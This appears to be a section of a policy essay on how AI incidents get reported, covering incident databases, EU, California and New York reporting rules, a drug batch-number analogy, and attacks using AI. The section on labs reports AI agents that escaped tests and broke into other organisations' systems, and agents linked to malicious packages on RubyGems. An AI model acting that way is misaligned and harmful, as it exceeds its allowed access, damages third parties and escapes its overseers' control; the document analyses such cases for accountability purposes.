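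The editors are not really to blame, since entering a placeholder is more honest than guessing and they mostly work from what journalists publish. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. However carefully these people read the news, they cannot see a software firm's router log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that existing collections lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used.

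A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry*, handles missing facts better. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate events involving AI agents and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. They required a source and a supporting quotation for each record, and marked a field as missing where the source did not establish the answer, so an analyst can at least see how much is unknown.

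Merging duplicate reports is easier than finding a common cause. Two articles about one event share a date, a place and often a quotation, whereas ten injuries from one model version may have only the version in common. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links new reports to earlier incidents with similar text. The software could plausibly connect two stories about chatbots giving wrong doses, but it would have more trouble connecting a wrong dose with a wrongly refused insurance claim, even if the same fault had caused both.

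### Who must report under the AI Act

Mandatory incident reports should be better than news reports because investigators can ask for facts that journalists never see, but their quality depends on who has to write them.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act puts the duty to report serious incidents on the provider of a high-risk system, in the clinic case the software firm. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the firm has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Article 26 separately requires the clinic to tell the firm immediately, and then the authorities. To do this, the clinic needs to know only which product it uses.

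The European Commission's draft template asks for the product's number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version. These details identify a firm's chatbot but may not reveal the model behind it. If ten firms used the same version of a model and each completed the template correctly, the authorities could identify all ten products and still see no obvious connection between them.

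Article 73 also doesn't require the firm to tell supplier B. The firm has to investigate, so it would probably contact B if it suspected the model. But if it blamed its own instructions, it might fix those and close the case. The article also has little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. If the chatbot is a medical device, most injuries are reported through the system for medical devices instead.

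Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers themselves to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but only if their general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the voluntary code of practice for these suppliers allows two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

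Such a report would name the right model, provided the supplier learned of the injury. The code expects suppliers to watch the news and make it easy for customers to contact them, but a clinic can't contact a supplier it can't identify. A supplier's own monitoring will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

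Missing logs also weaken the report. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the code that calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". If the software firm kept no record of which model answered, supplier B could truthfully say it could not reconstruct the chain.

### The Californian and New York laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers catastrophic harm, death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Harm to one patient who followed a model's bad advice would not qualify, even if the model were known.

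Members of the public can report to the same office. The law requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the model's name, so someone who doesn't know which model was involved can still report, but the office would then have to identify it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version adopts California's definition of an incident, so it would also exclude the patient's case.

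| Rule | Who must report | Could a deployer who doesn't know the model help? | Would the model's developer hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | The product's provider | Yes, by naming the product | Only if the provider or an authority tells it |
| Article 55 | The supplier of a model with systemic risk | Only if the message somehow reaches that supplier | It must already know in order to report |
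| SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | Yes, through the public channel, but only for extreme cases | It must already know, unless the state passes on a public report |
| RAISE Act | A large developer | Not through the developer's own duty to report | It must already know |

Article 73 gives authorities reports about products, while the other three have developers report what they already know. A small change to the forms could close much of this gap. A deployer that did not know which model it was using could give the seller's name, the time of the output and any request number, and the authority could pass these up the supply chain until somebody matched them to a version. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each entry on the form as known, estimated or unknown, and that follow-up reports carry the first report's number. With both changes, a later report could correct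 an entry of "model unknown".

Better official reports would not necessarily improve the public databases, because Article 73 reports go to authorities, not the public. Companies seldom volunteer the information elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that American and foreign companies must make with the US securities regulator, and found that the company involved had reported the incident in only 33 cases. Companies that only deployed someone else's system had warned investors beforehand about that type of risk in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system.

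### Batch numbers for biological medicines

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem with biological medicines, which manufacturers make in living cells. Two versions of such a medicine can have the same active substance without being identical, and even one company's product can change when its production process changes.

The case of Eprex, a treatment for anaemia, shows how product names in incident reports can help regulators find the source of harm. In 1998 its manufacturer replaced one stabilising ingredient with another. Over the next few years, some patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004, Bennett and colleagues counted 175 cases reported for Eprex since 1998, against 11 for NeoRecormon and 5 for Epogen, which belong to the same family of drugs. If the reports had named only the family,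 regulators would have seen 191 cases and had no reason to suspect one brand. Regulators changed how patients received Eprex, and the rate of new cases fell by more than 80%.

The brand name identified the product but not the cause of the fault. Researchers argued for years over whether the cause was the new ingredient, the syringes' rubber stoppers or the way people stored the drug. A model's name would help in the same limited way, by showing investigators where to start.

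Since 2012, EU law has required countries to take steps to identify the biological medicine in each report of a suspected side effect, including its name and batch number. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decided in 2017 that new biological medicines should instead have a meaningless four-letter suffix, as in infliximab-dyyb, so that similar products would have different names even without the brand. The Federal Trade Commission's staff had objected that doctors might take the suffix as a sign that the cheaper copies were inferior. AI companies could likewise object that naming a little-known model might make users think it is inferior.

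Studies suggest that people report product names much more reliably than batch numbers. Vermeer and colleagues examined American and European reports from 2004 to 2010. In Europe, more than nine in ten reports on types of medicine with competing copies identified the exact product, but only about a quarter of the American reports on biological medicines had a batch number. A later study led by Vermeer covered European reports from before and after the 2012 rule, and again found that most identified the product and few identified the batch. The rule does not seem to have solved the problem of missing batch numbers, and it is less clear what the American suffix has added, because brand names were often already enough to identify the product.

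Batch numbers are probably missing from many reports because a patient remembers the brand or still has the box, while the batch number may be on packaging that a nurse threw away weeks earlier. A model's version is the equivalent of a batch number, so a law that only asks clinics to report it may get a similarly poor response. Far more reports would include the version if the chatbot's software automatically saved it in the transcript and the reporting form copied it from there, which should be easier than capturing the batch number of a glass vial.

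### Labs whose agents broke into other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About a week later, Anthropic said that models it was testing had hacked three organisations (ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026)). Meta had also disclosed such an incident by 11 August, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026).

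Anthropic, rather than the victims, seems to have identified its models as the source of the three break-ins. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic AI Models Broke Containment, Hit 3 Companies*, reports that Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement. This short second-hand account is weak evidence. If it is right, Anthropic already had the records it needed but examined them only after a competitor's admission, and the organisations could have gone on investigating an unknown intruder.

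The AI Incident Database lists an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly reached a real company's systems during a security evaluation that Anthropic ran with the firm Irregular. The record is unusually precise because Anthropic itself named the model. Few entries about fraud identify the exact version of the system and what it was doing at the time. Oddly, the database still lists this incident under a placeholder for the developer, *AI agent system developers*.

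Anthropic also later published detailed transcripts. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) describes how the data scientist Colin Fraser worked through more than 1,000 pages on one incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, an index of Python software. An outsider could check what that model had done, which is impossible when a report describes the system only as an "AI agent". But Anthropic chose what to release, so the transcripts cannot show whether it found every case.

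In another case, the AI Incident Database's *Software developers* page records that outside researchers linked a flood of malicious packages on RubyGems, a software registry, to OpenAI agents. The incident dates from 11 May 2026, but it has a higher database number than the Claude Opus 4.7 incident of 30 July. If editors number entries in the order they add them, they added this one at least 11 weeks after the event. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed over 500 packages, presumably without needing to know which model was responsible.

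The American laws might not have required any of these disclosures. Under California's definition, a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury, so a break-in that only makes an organisation lose time and data doesn't qualify. The European code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, though a lab could dispute whether it applies to a model still in testing. Disclosure therefore seems to have depended a good deal on the labs' willingness to search their records and publish what they found.

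### Attackers who use open models or resold access

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Because criminals do not publish transcripts, who could identify the model depends on how the attacker obtained it.

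| Source of the model | Who could identify it |
|---|---|
| A lab's own agent during a test | The lab, from its test records |
| An ordinary account with a supplier | The supplier, if somebody gives it a time and a target to search for |
| Resold or stolen access | The supplier can identify the model, but perhaps only the reseller can identify the customer |
| An open model on the attacker's own machines | The attacker, or investigators who seize the machines |

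The victim is missing from the table because its records normally show network addresses, accounts and commands, none of which identifies a model. A victim could ask the large suppliers whether any of their models had contacted its systems at a particular time. A match would let the supplier close the account and look for the attacker's other targets. If no supplier found a match, the attacker might have used an open model, a supplier the victim hadn't asked, or no AI at all.

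The system's name matters much less for defence. The Centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. A hospital can fix the weakness an attacker used without knowing which model found it.
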